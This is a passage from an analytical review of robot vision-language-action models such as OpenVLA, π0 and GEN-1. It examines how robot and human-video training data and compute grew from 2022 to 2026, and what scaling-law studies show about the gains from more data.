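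OpenVLA had matched or beaten RT-2-X, the largest model, at one eighth the size. But its 20-point lead on WidowX makes its design look better than it was. Every recording in Bridge began with an all-zero action, and a policy that learned from them tended to freeze, much as Toyota's policies did after learning from operators who were slow to start. The OpenVLA team deleted those first steps. They could not retrain RT-2-X, so they always used its second-choice action, as its own developers had done, and they believe RT-2-X was still at a disadvantage. OpenVLA had also learned from nearly three times as many recordings. On the four WidowX tasks that tested new objects and instructions, RT-2-X was slightly ahead, at 39% to 36%.

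More data did not always help OpenVLA either. The team added DROID, a more varied dataset, to the training mixture, but the model kept predicting DROID's actions badly. They removed the dataset for the last third of training and suggested that a larger model might be needed.

The team also compared OpenVLA with Diffusion Policy, a method that learns each new task from scratch. Both received 10 to 150 demonstrations per task on a Franka arm. Diffusion Policy poured corn into a pot in every trial under familiar conditions, while OpenVLA did so in half of its trials. When the robot had to put one of three named objects on a plate, OpenVLA scored 75% and Diffusion Policy 25%. OpenVLA predicted one step at a time, about six times a second, which made its movements less smooth.

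Outside researchers soon worked on that weakness. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version that replaces the action tokens with continuous numbers and predicts a whole chunk of actions at once, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning by another group, used the released code and model. Neither project would have been possible with RT-2-X.

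### π0: more hours and harder movements

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from Physical Intelligence, aimed at tasks that need two hands and fine control. Its backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The team added an "action expert", a second set of 300 million parameters within the same transformer. PaliGemma's parameters process images and text, while the action expert processes joint positions and movements and can use what the backbone has computed.

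The action expert uses flow matching to turn noise into a chunk of 50 movement steps over ten rounds of calculation. The computer processes the pictures and the instruction once, then repeats only the calculations for the movements. This let π0 control robots at up to 50 steps a second.

Physical Intelligence recorded about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot configurations, mostly with two-armed robots. Open datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, supplied 9.1% of the training mixture. The company's recordings covered 68 tasks, which were defined more broadly than RT-1's 744 commands. Clearing a table counted as one task, although it involved many kinds of dishes, cups and rubbish, and handling each kind might have been a separate command for RT-1.

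Laundry was overrepresented in the recordings, so the team weighted each combination of task and robot by *n*^0.43, where *n* is its amount of data. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore had only about seven times the weight.

Pretraining used all the data, including clumsy demonstrations, which show a robot how to recover from mistakes. Fine-tuning then used cleaner recordings of a single task, from about five hours for the simplest task to more than 100 hours for the hardest. Black and colleagues report that a policy trained only on clean data was brittle because that data contained few mistakes.

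Before fine-tuning, π0 folded shirts and cleared simple tables almost perfectly. Its pretraining data included these tasks, so the result is little evidence of transfer to new ones. π0 also scored higher than OpenVLA and Octo on all five tasks in this test, even when the team trained all three on the same data and gave π0 no more training steps than the others. OpenVLA was at a serious disadvantage on this data because it could not output actions in chunks (several at a time). Each score was an average of ten trials, with partial credit.

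The tasks used to test fine-tuning were harder, and some took 5 to 20 minutes. They included folding crumpled laundry, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. With both robot pretraining and fine-tuning, π0 earned more than half the available points on every task. It usually did better than the same design trained with only one of those stages, and the advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. However, a robot can earn half the points on a task while seldom finishing it. The team acknowledged that π0 did not perform every task reliably and that they could not predict how much data near-perfect performance would need.

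On simpler new tasks, the pretrained version of π0 sometimes scored twice as high as one trained only on data from the task. But fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA and Octo did worse than older methods trained from scratch on each task, so pretraining on robot data did not guarantee an advantage on tasks requiring dexterity. Physical Intelligence later tested what this study had largely left out, evaluating π0.5 and π0.7 in unfamiliar homes and on new tasks, and π*0.6 for reliability and speed.

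### Words from the web, movements from robots

Web pretraining mainly improved the robots' recognition of words and objects, while the robots learned their movements from robot data. The best evidence for both claims comes from experiments that changed one factor and kept the others the same.

To test the value of web knowledge, Brohan and colleagues trained the 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 without web pretraining. It succeeded in 9% of tests with new objects, backgrounds and places, compared with 42% when web pretraining was added to the same robot data. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because such a large network learns poorly from a modest number of demonstrations, and the much smaller RT-1 reached 32%. RT-2's lead also depended on size, since the 55-billion-parameter version reached 52% with the same training.

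The OpenVLA team ran a cleaner test by training two vision-language models, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, on the same robot recordings. With one object in view, the two policies performed about equally well. With several objects in view, when the robot had to handle the one named in its instruction, the LLaVA policy scored 35 percentage points higher. The better pretrained model helped the robot choose the right object but did not improve how it handled a single one.

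π0 gives weaker support. Step-by-step commands from a person improved its performance, but brought no overall gain for a version without web pretraining, which followed language less accurately. That version was also one seventh the size.

Some of the evidence that robot data supplied movements comes from RT-2-X. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on tasks involving skills and objects that were missing from its own recordings but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the WidowX arm. RT-2, trained without the pooled data, succeeded 27% of the time, while RT-2-X succeeded 76% of the time. When the team removed Bridge from the training data, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 43%. Both models had the same web pretraining and did equally well in the other tests of new objects, so better recognition probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

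In *OpenVLA*'s tests, adding recordings from other robots to the Bridge data improved the model's reaching but not its choice of object. In Bridge's recordings from the sink used for testing, the gripper always started directly above its target. When a test began that way, a model trained only on Bridge put an aubergine in a pot in eight of ten trials. When the gripper started elsewhere and had to reach across, that model succeeded in two of ten. The full model succeeded in all 20 trials. When the robot had to choose between the aubergine and a red bottle, the Bridge-only model scored 8 out of 10 and the full model 7.5.

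The two halves also take different amounts of work to improve. A team can replace its vision-language model when a better one appears, as Google had done with SayCan's language model, but teaching a robot to fold towels requires someone to record a robot folding towels.

Robot data also changes how a policy processes images. OpenVLA reports that keeping the image-processing part of the model fixed during fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 70% to 47%. The paper suggests that pretraining on web images may not have captured enough fine spatial detail for precise control.

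## How robot data and computing grew, 2022 to 2026

π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations in 2024. By August 2026, one company was training on more than a million hours, a hundred times as much. Those hours showed people using their hands, however, and no robot appeared in them. Published collections of robot recordings grew much more slowly, so the growth rate of "robot data" depends mainly on what counts as robot data.

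### What each source records and lacks

Every movement in a teleoperation recording is one that the robot can make, but each hour of recording requires an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. To collect 10,000 hours a week, a company would need 250 robots, each operated for 40 hours.

Capture devices record manual work without a robot. The start-up Generalist AI collects data in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). It uses "data hands", which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers that capture small movements and images during manual work. Generalist argues that people work faster and more fluidly with its devices than at a robot's controls, where they see poorly, feel no forces and face delays.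 However, the recordings lack the joint positions and motor limits of the robot that will do the job. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues object that hand-held and worn grippers make it hard to work naturally, so they filmed people's own hands.

First-person (egocentric) video needs only a head strap and a smartphone. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that one supplier, Micro1, has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming themselves doing chores such as cooking and cleaning. They send in more than 160,000 hours a month, or sixteen times π0's whole dataset. But O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video contains no joint torques or touch. Software also has to estimate where the hands are in three dimensions.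 Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to judge how far a hand had closed around an object, so their policy learned from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

Footage costs more to prepare for training than to film. An unnamed industry expert told ChinaTalk that an hour costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Yang reports that the founder of the annotation company Objectways estimates that only about half of footage is usable. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) started with about 104,000 hours from five public sources and kept exactly 50,000. They removed stretches in which the hands were out of view, the estimated hand positions jumped or little was happening. Because the final total is so round, they may have left out some usable video too. Still,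 a dataset reported as a million hours may contain far fewer hours fit for training.

Simulation can give robots unlimited practice, and it works well for walking and even backflips. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) explains that contact depends on friction and tiny deformations that are extremely difficult to measure, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

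Whole-body movement is an easier case. In a June 2026 talk, Yuke Zhu of the University of Texas and NVIDIA described SONIC, a humanoid robot controller that learned in simulation to copy motion-capture recordings of people. According to the edited Chinese text of the talk by 陈 (2026), *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？*, the training took 9,000 processor-hours and amounted to thousands of years of robot experience. The text lists the human recordings as 100 million frames and more than 10,700 hours, or fewer than three frames a second. That is far too slow for motion capture, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

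A robot can also record its own practice or paid work. The recordings match its hardware exactly and include its mistakes. But a robot has to be fairly good at a task before anyone will pay for its work, and even practice has to start with some successes, as it did for the robot arms in QT-Opt.

### The largest collections

The largest collections now come from people. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. O'Shei reports that NVIDIA has a collection of the same size, Human-1M, and has released a tenth of it. The dataset behind *HumanNet* (2026) also reaches a million hours, but it includes video shot by onlookers. Paxton (2026) notes in *Ep#102* that the company Lightwheel has released 100,000 hours of first-person video. The table lists sizes as the makers report them.

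| Kind of data | Date | Collection | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings | December 2022 | RT-1 | 130,000 demonstrations |
| Robot recordings | October 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million recordings |
| Robot recordings | October 2024 | π0 | about 10,000 hours |
| Robot recordings | November 2026 | Robot data used by Ma and colleagues | 14,600 hours |
| People with capture devices | November 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 hours |
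| People with capture devices | April 2026 | GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours |
| First-person video | 2022 | Ego4D | about 3,000 hours |
| First-person video | By June 2026 | EgoScale | 20,000 hours |
| First-person video | August 2026 | DYNA-2 | over 1 million hours |
| First-person video | September 2026 | Lightwheel's EgoSuite-Open100K | 100,000 hours |
| First-person video | November 2026 | NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1 million hours |
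| First- and third-person video | May 2026 | HumanNet | 1 million hours |
| Simulation | By June 2026 | SONIC | thousands of years |
| Robots' own practice | 2018 | QT-Opt | 800 robot-hours |
| Robots' own work | August 2025 | Ambi Robotics | 22 years, or about 190,000 hours |

Open X-Embodiment is hard to compare in hours because its size is usually given in recordings. Lin and colleagues trained on a 1,150-hour subset whose recordings averaged about nine seconds. If the rest are similar in length, a million recordings come to about 2,500 hours. Hours of robot recordings would then have grown fourfold from 2023 to 2024, and by only about half in the next two years. First-person video grew more than 300-fold between 2022 and 2026.

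Companies may hold far more robot data than this. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model, with "over 100k hours of real-world trajectories" in its title. If robots recorded all of those hours, the largest robot dataset grew tenfold in less than two years. But Generalist also uses "trajectories" for data from people wearing its devices, so the hours in the title may not all come from robots.

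### Which sources help when mixed

The 2026 co-training study by Lin and colleagues, which compared 89 policies, is the broadest test of which data is worth adding. The team started with 523 hours of data from Toyota's own robots, of which 45 hours were simulated. They then added other sources one at a time, including 1,150 hours from other robots, 2,271 hours of first-person video, and pictures paired with text.

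None of the additions made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policies had already learned. Pictures with text, written descriptions of the robot's movements, and recordings from other robots all helped with new tasks, changes in lighting or texture, and instructions that required identifying an object. Recordings from other robots were most useful in a first phase of training, before the policy specialized in its own robot. Pictures with text were worth keeping throughout training, perhaps because a policy trained only on robot data starts to lose what it had learned earlier.

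The benefit of first-person video depended on how the team used it. Video helped when a vision-language model described the motion in words and the policy trained on the descriptions. The team also tried latent actions, which are codes a network learns to summarize what changes between frames. These helped when Toyota's robot data was scarce, but the benefit faded as that data grew. Video therefore seems to have helped mainly by improving the policy's ability to recognize objects and interpret language, much as web data had done for RT-2.

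The gains added up when the team combined the useful sources. The final policy succeeded in 72.6% of trials on new simulated tasks, although the objects and surroundings were familiar. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations per task, it averaged 90.2% task completion on three long real-world chores. Lin and colleagues report this as a 22.8% improvement over fine-tuning a policy pretrained only on Toyota's data.

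Kareer and colleagues, working with Physical Intelligence, tried to extract the exact movements of people's hands from video. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four chores, tracked 17 points on each hand, and treated the hand as another robot's gripper. They then fine-tuned π0.5, the successor to π0, on equal parts human and robot data. Each test included something that only the human video had shown. For example, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, while the video showed people sorting them by colour.

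| Chore | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

The egg result is the most interesting, because 57% is close to what a robot would get by placing eggs at random in two cartons. The robot seems to have learned a rule from the video. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) says performance roughly doubled overall. It doubled on the spice rack and the dresser, but the average of the four figures in the table rises from 42 to 66, an increase of a little over half.

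Human video helped only if the model had already learned from varied robot data. The team repeated the experiment with versions of the model pretrained on different shares of the company's combinations of scenes and tasks. Adding human video brought no benefit when the share was zero or a quarter, but clear gains when it was three quarters or more. The gains were largest when pretraining also included other types of robot. The less-trained versions represented human and robot images very differently, while in the best-trained ones the representations overlapped. At least with this method, human video therefore complements robot data.

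The human video improved both the choice of steps and their execution. π0.5 first writes down the next step and then generates the movement. When the researchers used the video to train only the choice of steps, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by reaching for a bottle that was already on the tray. Small cameras on people's wrists helped with the dresser and the table, but made little difference on the other two chores.

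Kareer and colleagues collected the spice-rack video in the same kitchen where they later tested the robot. A few hours of such targeted video can be useful, but a million hours of strangers cooking might help much less per hour. Human video was nearly as good as robot data for the egg and dresser tasks, but on the table task, recordings from the target robot gave a score of 65% and human data alone gave 25%.

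Larger studies suggest that more general video helps too. *HumanScale* (2026) compares pretraining on human video with pretraining on equal amounts of robot data, up to 5,000 hours. After the same further training on a robot, human video gave better results, especially in unfamiliar conditions, though the team calls its findings preliminary. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports gains from training a model to predict the next images in 15,000 hours of video, even without labels for the hand movements. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings to train a policy that receives a picture of the desired result. Its out-of-the-box success on 20 real-world tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. The improvement took about three times as much human data as robot data, and the robot still failed more than two thirds of the time.

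These methods still need some robot data. EgoScale's 20,000 hours of video all came from people, and Zhu said that robots supplied less than 1% of the project's data. But EconoTimes notes that EgoScale also relied on matched demonstrations by humans and robots, followed by further robot training.

### Half a million hours at Generalist

Generalist reported in November 2025 that its dataset held 270,000 hours and was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, a rate it described as accelerating. It reported over half a million hours when it released its next model, GEN-1. The release was on 3 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026).

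If the growth was exponential, the dataset doubled about every 5.6 months. That would be slightly faster than text datasets for language models, which have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*.

Steady growth fits the two totals as well as exponential growth does. If the first total dates from early November, the two announcements were 21 weeks apart. Starting from the first total, Generalist would have reached 480,000 hours by adding 10,000 a week, or about 500,000 by adding 11,000. An exponential curve through both totals starts at about 7,700 hours a week in November, below the rate Generalist was already reporting. The company may well have sped up, but two rounded totals are not enough to tell. A third total could help, because by November 2026 steady growth at 11,000 hours a week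 would give about 840,000 hours, while doubling every 5.6 months would give about 1.2 million.

Calling this robot data is also misleading. In its GEN-0 announcement, Generalist said the data came from thousands of devices "and robots", and compared the total with the largest robotics datasets. In April it said that it had pretrained both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using recordings from people wearing devices. It added robot data only after pretraining, about one hour for each task in the GEN-1 announcement. Generalist therefore has about 50 times as many hours of data as π0 had, but the data is of a different kind.

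Generalist says that data quality and variety matter more than volume. As evidence, it published prediction errors for models pretrained on eight datasets from three suppliers, some collected for specific tasks and others from people doing whatever they liked. Within each group of test tasks, the best and worst errors differ by less than 5%. Generalist did not give the datasets' sizes in this comparison, so it cannot show whether variety matters more than volume. Generalist's claim that error falls predictably with more data is based on a separate fitted law.

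### The 100,000-year gap

Using common rules for converting words and images into time, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, roughly the size of π0's, and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as those models' training data would take about 100,000 years.

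He does not think the world will have to wait that long. He accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon. He proposes building robots that are useful now by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". The software has separate modules for jobs such as planning a path, so that engineers can test and repair each one. The robots record data while doing useful work, and engineers use that data to improve them and gradually extend them to similar tasks.

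Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sort packages without supervision, although a few times an hour they drop one and need a person's help. Over four years they handled more than 100 million packages and together recorded 22 years of data. The company used this data to help its robots learn to stack packages, a quite different skill from sorting.

At 5.5 years of data per calendar year, Ambi would need about 18,000 years to close the gap, so closing it sooner depends on much larger fleets. Ten thousand robots working around the clock could do it in ten years, but they would have to do varied work, because 100,000 years of package sorting would not teach a robot to cook. The difficulty is getting robots into enough different jobs before they are general-purpose.

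Generalist's half a million hours comes to about 57 years, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Collecting that much would take about 1,700 years at a steady 10,000 hours a week. If the total doubled every 5.6 months, it would take just under eleven doublings, or about five years.

To reach the five-year figure, Generalist would have to be collecting about 25 million hours a week by the end, which would take more than 600,000 people recording for 40 hours each. If preparing an hour cost 500 yuan, as the estimate for video suggests, the total cost would be about 440 billion yuan. Exponential growth could continue for a while, but the two totals give little reason to expect eleven doublings. The 1,700-year figure is no better as a forecast, because it assumes that one company never expands and that no one else collects anything,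 when Micro1 alone receives about 219 years of video a year.

The target is also uncertain, because it depends on which language model is used for comparison. At 250 words a minute and about one and a third tokens a word, a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour, so 100,000 years of non-stop reading covers about 17.5 trillion tokens. This is close to the size of today's largest text datasets, which Construction Physics puts at tens of trillions. But GPT-3, the language model released in 2020, learned from only about 300 billion tokens. That is 15 million hours of reading, or 1,700 years, which is nearly 60 times less. Generalist could collect that many hours in about 28 years at a steady 10,000 a week, or in a little over two years with the 5.6-month doubling.

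More basically, an hour of reading and an hour of robot data may not be comparable. In Toyota's format, with the FAST compression that Lin and colleagues used, an hour of two-armed movement comes to about 95,000 tokens, nearly five times what a person reads in an hour, not counting the camera images. But much of the robot data is repetitive. A policy probably learns little from the thousandth recording of somebody folding the same towel, whereas a sentence can summarize something that took years to find out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also recognize a cup before it is trained on any robot data, so robots may not need as much data as language models do.

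Arian Sadeghi, who runs robotics data at Micro1, told Yang that robots need "probably billions of hours". One billion hours is about 114,000 years, so he and Goldberg roughly agree. But Sadeghi sells data and Goldberg's company sells engineered robots, and neither has tested how much data is enough.

### Computing and the pretrained backbone

Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train 26 manipulation models that their developers had tested on real robots. It measured computing in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. It then fitted a trend to 14 of the models, each among the five largest up to its release. The trend line rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in January 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, or about 4.5-fold a year. Its 90% band in August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, a 21-fold range.

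The computing used for the largest AI models of all kinds grew about fivefold a year over the same period. Its trend line was about 44 times higher than that for robot models in 2018 and about 100 times higher in 2025, so robot models were not catching up. Epoch AI describes this gap when it says that the largest manipulation models typically use about 1% of frontier computing.

Epoch AI's totals include the full training history of every network that affects the robot's actions, including the pretrained backbone. RT-2's total, for example, includes the computing used to train its vision-language model, PaLI-X, and the two models from which Google built PaLI-X. Epoch AI could separate out the robot-specific training for ten models. The largest amount was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, which is roughly a sixth of that model's total and less than a thousandth of the frontier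 trend. Much of the apparent growth in robot computing is therefore growth in the language and image models that robot teams adopted.

The trend line also fits recent years poorly. RT-2, from July 2023, used 5.7 × 10²³ operations, and GR00T-N1.5, from June 2025, used 5.8 × 10²³. The highest total, 2.5 × 10²⁴, belongs to two 2022 systems that used the language model PaLM. One of them, SayCan, used PaLM only to help choose skills, but the method counts all of PaLM's training. Every 2025 model in the series falls below the line. On these figures, most of the growth came before 2023. Larger models may still have existed in 2025, because Epoch AI left out many that it couldn't reliably estimate, including Gemini Robotics.

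Total computing is not a good measure of ability either. π0 used about a ninth as much computing as RT-2 but could fold laundry, which RT-2 could not.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of computing is not what holds robots back. Many of the strongest systems come from laboratories that train much larger models for other purposes, so those laboratories could use more computing for robots if it helped. Based partly on private correspondence with roboticists, Epoch AI attributes the limit to scarce data and says hardware may also be a constraint. Generalist's figures are consistent with this explanation. Its computers can process 6.85 years of recordings in one day of training, so a single pass through its 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. Its staff and contributors took about a week to collect just over one year of recordings.

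Epoch AI suggests that the unused computing could bring faster gains if data stops being scarce. But a robot can only use a larger model if the model still responds several times a second, a requirement that had already kept RT-1 small.

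## What more data buys: scaling laws and controlled comparisons

More data has made robots better in most experiments, as we would expect if a shortage of data holds them back, but the size of the improvement varies widely. For instance, a policy learns more from fifty demonstrations in a new kitchen than from another fifty in the old one. The results also depend on how teams measure improvement, since some count the tasks a robot finishes, while others only check how closely a model predicts recorded movements.

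### The power law

Researchers usually summarize the benefit of more data with a power law. Generalist uses this one for its GEN-0 models:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^α

*D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *L* is the error that the law predicts for a model trained on it. The exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as *D* grows. The constant *D*c is the amount of data at which the predicted error would be 1. Researchers train several models on different amounts of data, then choose the values of α and *D*c that best fit the measured errors.

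Under this law, halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. For illustration, that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times as much, if α = 0.1, and 2^3.33, or about 10 times as much, if α = 0.3. A team with 1,000 hours of recordings would need about a million hours in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Each further halving multiplies the requirement by the same factor, so even with α = 0.3, cutting the error to an eighth takes about 1,000 times the original data.

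Real prediction errors probably have a floor, if only because two people never fold a towel in exactly the same way and no model can predict exactly how the next person will fold it. The formula above lets the error fall to zero, so some researchers add a constant to it. Without the constant, the formula is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, which is easy to extend far beyond the measurements. If there is a floor, the extended line will eventually underestimate the error.

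### New places against repeated demonstrations

RT-1's developers had concluded that variety in the data mattered more than quantity, but their recordings all came from similar kitchens. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai, reports a much more thorough test. The team recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. Each policy learned a single task and took no instructions, so the results concern transfer to new places and objects, not instruction-following.

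Most of the experiments used two tasks, pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. The bottle stayed capped during tests. Testers scored each step out of three without knowing which policy was running, and the team rescaled the total so that a perfect score was 1.

In the main experiment, the team recorded each task in 32 places, with a different set of objects in each. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-and-object pairs and tested them in eight new places with new objects. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. The same was true when the team varied only the objects or only the places, though the policies handled new objects better than new places. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) gives the range of exponents as 0.446 to 0.844. At those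 values, halving the gap takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many places or objects.

Repeating demonstrations helped only up to a point. In one test, the team drew on some 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, with four sets of objects in each, and scores stopped improving at about 800. With one set of objects per place, scores levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or 50 per place in each case. Recording several sets of objects in each place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16.

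A likely explanation is that 50 demonstrations are enough to show a bottle in most of the positions it could occupy on one table. The next 50 show the same table under the same lamp, so the policy can't learn from them that the table and lamp are irrelevant, as it could from demonstrations in a second room.

The team then applied this recipe to folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people needed one afternoon to record 50 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places. In eight new places, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5% of trials and the charger policy in 90%. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so the Wilson interval for the charger runs from 77% to 96%. Both tasks have only two steps. If every task were this easy, the same four people could record demonstrations for a thousand tasks in 500 afternoons, but the result would be a thousand separate policies that each fail about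 one time in ten.

The power law implies that pushing the failure rate much lower would take far more data. The Tsinghua team estimated from its fitted curve that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, each with its own objects, which is 37 times as many as it had used. The team did not test this prediction. Each curve had only six points, too few to tell whether the error would level off above zero.

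### An average over 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson looked for similar curves across the field. They screened 327 papers on robot foundation models and on language models used in robotics, and found that 13% included some kind of scaling experiment. Many of these papers reported several series of results, such as one for each task, which gave 424 series in all. They fitted a separate curve for the failure rate to each of the 214 series with at least three points, and included a constant for the level below which the failure rate would not fall.

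| What increased | Series averaged | Mean exponent | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Computing | 24 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 736 times |

The last column applies only to failures above the floor. The computing row has the weakest evidence, because all 24 of its series come from one paper.

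The exponent also depended on task familiarity, averaging 0.389 for tasks like those in the training data and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. At those rates, halving failures would take about 6 times the data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times for unfamiliar ones. These multiples are imprecise because the averages come from only 15 and 27 series, respectively, but more data does seem to improve performance faster on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

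Pooled exponents don't reliably predict how a particular robot will improve. The pooled series come from both simulated and real arms and cover tasks of very different difficulty, so their average doesn't describe any actual system. The typical series also covered only a tenfold range of data, while the median exponent implies that halving failures takes 24 times as much data. Most teams therefore never observed the halving their curves predict.

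Sartor and Thompson report that a power law explained a median of 93% of the variation in the data series, against 60% for a straight line. This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because their power law has three adjustable values and many of the series have only three points. Such a curve can pass through almost any three points that fall and then flatten out.

Selection probably makes the gains look more dependable than they are. Sartor and Thompson averaged only exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the series. This excluded series in which more data made the robot worse, along with some in which failures fell unusually fast. They could also analyse only published results, and they suspect that researchers tend to report tasks where their models succeed and omit those where the success rate stays at zero.

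They also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found a data exponent of about 0.095 for language models. But this comparison is between a robot's failure rate and a language model's error in predicting text. These could fall at different rates even within one system, so it doesn't establish much. The best success rate in each series averaged 67%, so most of these robots are still far from reliable enough for factories or households.

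### GEN-0: a law for prediction error

Generalist made two claims about scaling when it announced GEN-0 in November 2025. The first is that small models stop learning from additional data. The company trained models of several sizes and measured their prediction error on a long task absent from training. The 1-billion-parameter models stopped improving early, while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. Generalist calls the stall "ossification" and believes nobody had observed it in robotics before.

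This is plausible, and it fits O'Neill and colleagues' explanation of why the small RT-1-X did worse when it trained on pooled data. But Generalist describes the change as a phase transition, and the gap between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters is wide enough that the improvement could have been gradual. The company also doesn't say whether it tuned the training settings separately for each size, and a small model can stop improving because the settings suit a larger one.

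The second claim is that the amount of pretraining data predicts a model's error after fine-tuning. Generalist took models pretrained on different portions of its data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16. For a set called Clothes Handling, which includes buttoning and hanging up clothes, the company fitted the power law and used it to predict the error of a model pretrained on a billion recordings.

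These curves all show prediction error. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots and found that more pretraining raised the average success rate when each model was fine-tuned on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from models with both the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data, about a hundred times as much as in the smallest test. The 99% is therefore a peak result and does not show what pretraining achieves alone.

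Outsiders can check very little of this. The text of the announcement gives no values for α or *D*c, so a reader can't calculate how much ten times the data would help. It also doesn't give the number of robot trials, and describes no release of the data or the models. Generalist says that its estimates guide conversations about its partners' tasks, so it has a commercial interest in a law that makes collecting more data look reliably worthwhile. The direction of the result agrees with other teams' findings, but so far the only evidence for the law itself is the company's own report.

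### Success rates from 2,500 to 60,000 hours

Two other projects reported in more detail how their robots' performance changed as the data grew. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present LingBot-VLA, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Robbyant. They pretrained versions on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings of teleoperated two-armed robots, then tested them on 25 tasks. Success rates and partial-credit scores rose steadily with more data, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. The trend was broadly the same across three types of robot.

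Although the scaling curve was rising, absolute success rates were low. In a larger test of 100 tasks on four types of robot, the full LingBot-VLA model succeeded 16.9% of the time after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task. The same team fine-tuned π0.5 on the same demonstrations, and it succeeded 13.0% of the time. Average partial-credit scores were about twice as high, at 35.2% for LingBot-VLA and 27.3% for π0.5. Results varied widely by task. On one robot, LingBot-VLA succeeded in every trial of one task and in none of the trials on dozens of others.

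Six months later, the company released a successor, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Foundation to Application*. They pretrained it on 60,000 hours of data, about 50,000 from robots and the rest from first-person video, and compared the two versions on nine tasks from the same test.

| Robot | LingBot-VLA | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgileX Cobot Magic, success | 30.0% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
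| AgileX Cobot Magic, partial credit | 58.2% | 66.2% | 59.1% |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, success | 15.6% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Galaxea R1 Pro, partial credit | 32.7% | 34.6% | 27.4% |

The success rates are consistent with ten trials per task, which would make the gain on the first robot four more successes in 90 trials. Results on individual tasks changed sharply in both directions. With the new version, success at retrieving a keychain on the AgileX robot rose from 60% to 100%, but success at taking a bowl out of a microwave on the Galaxea robot fell from 100% to 30%.

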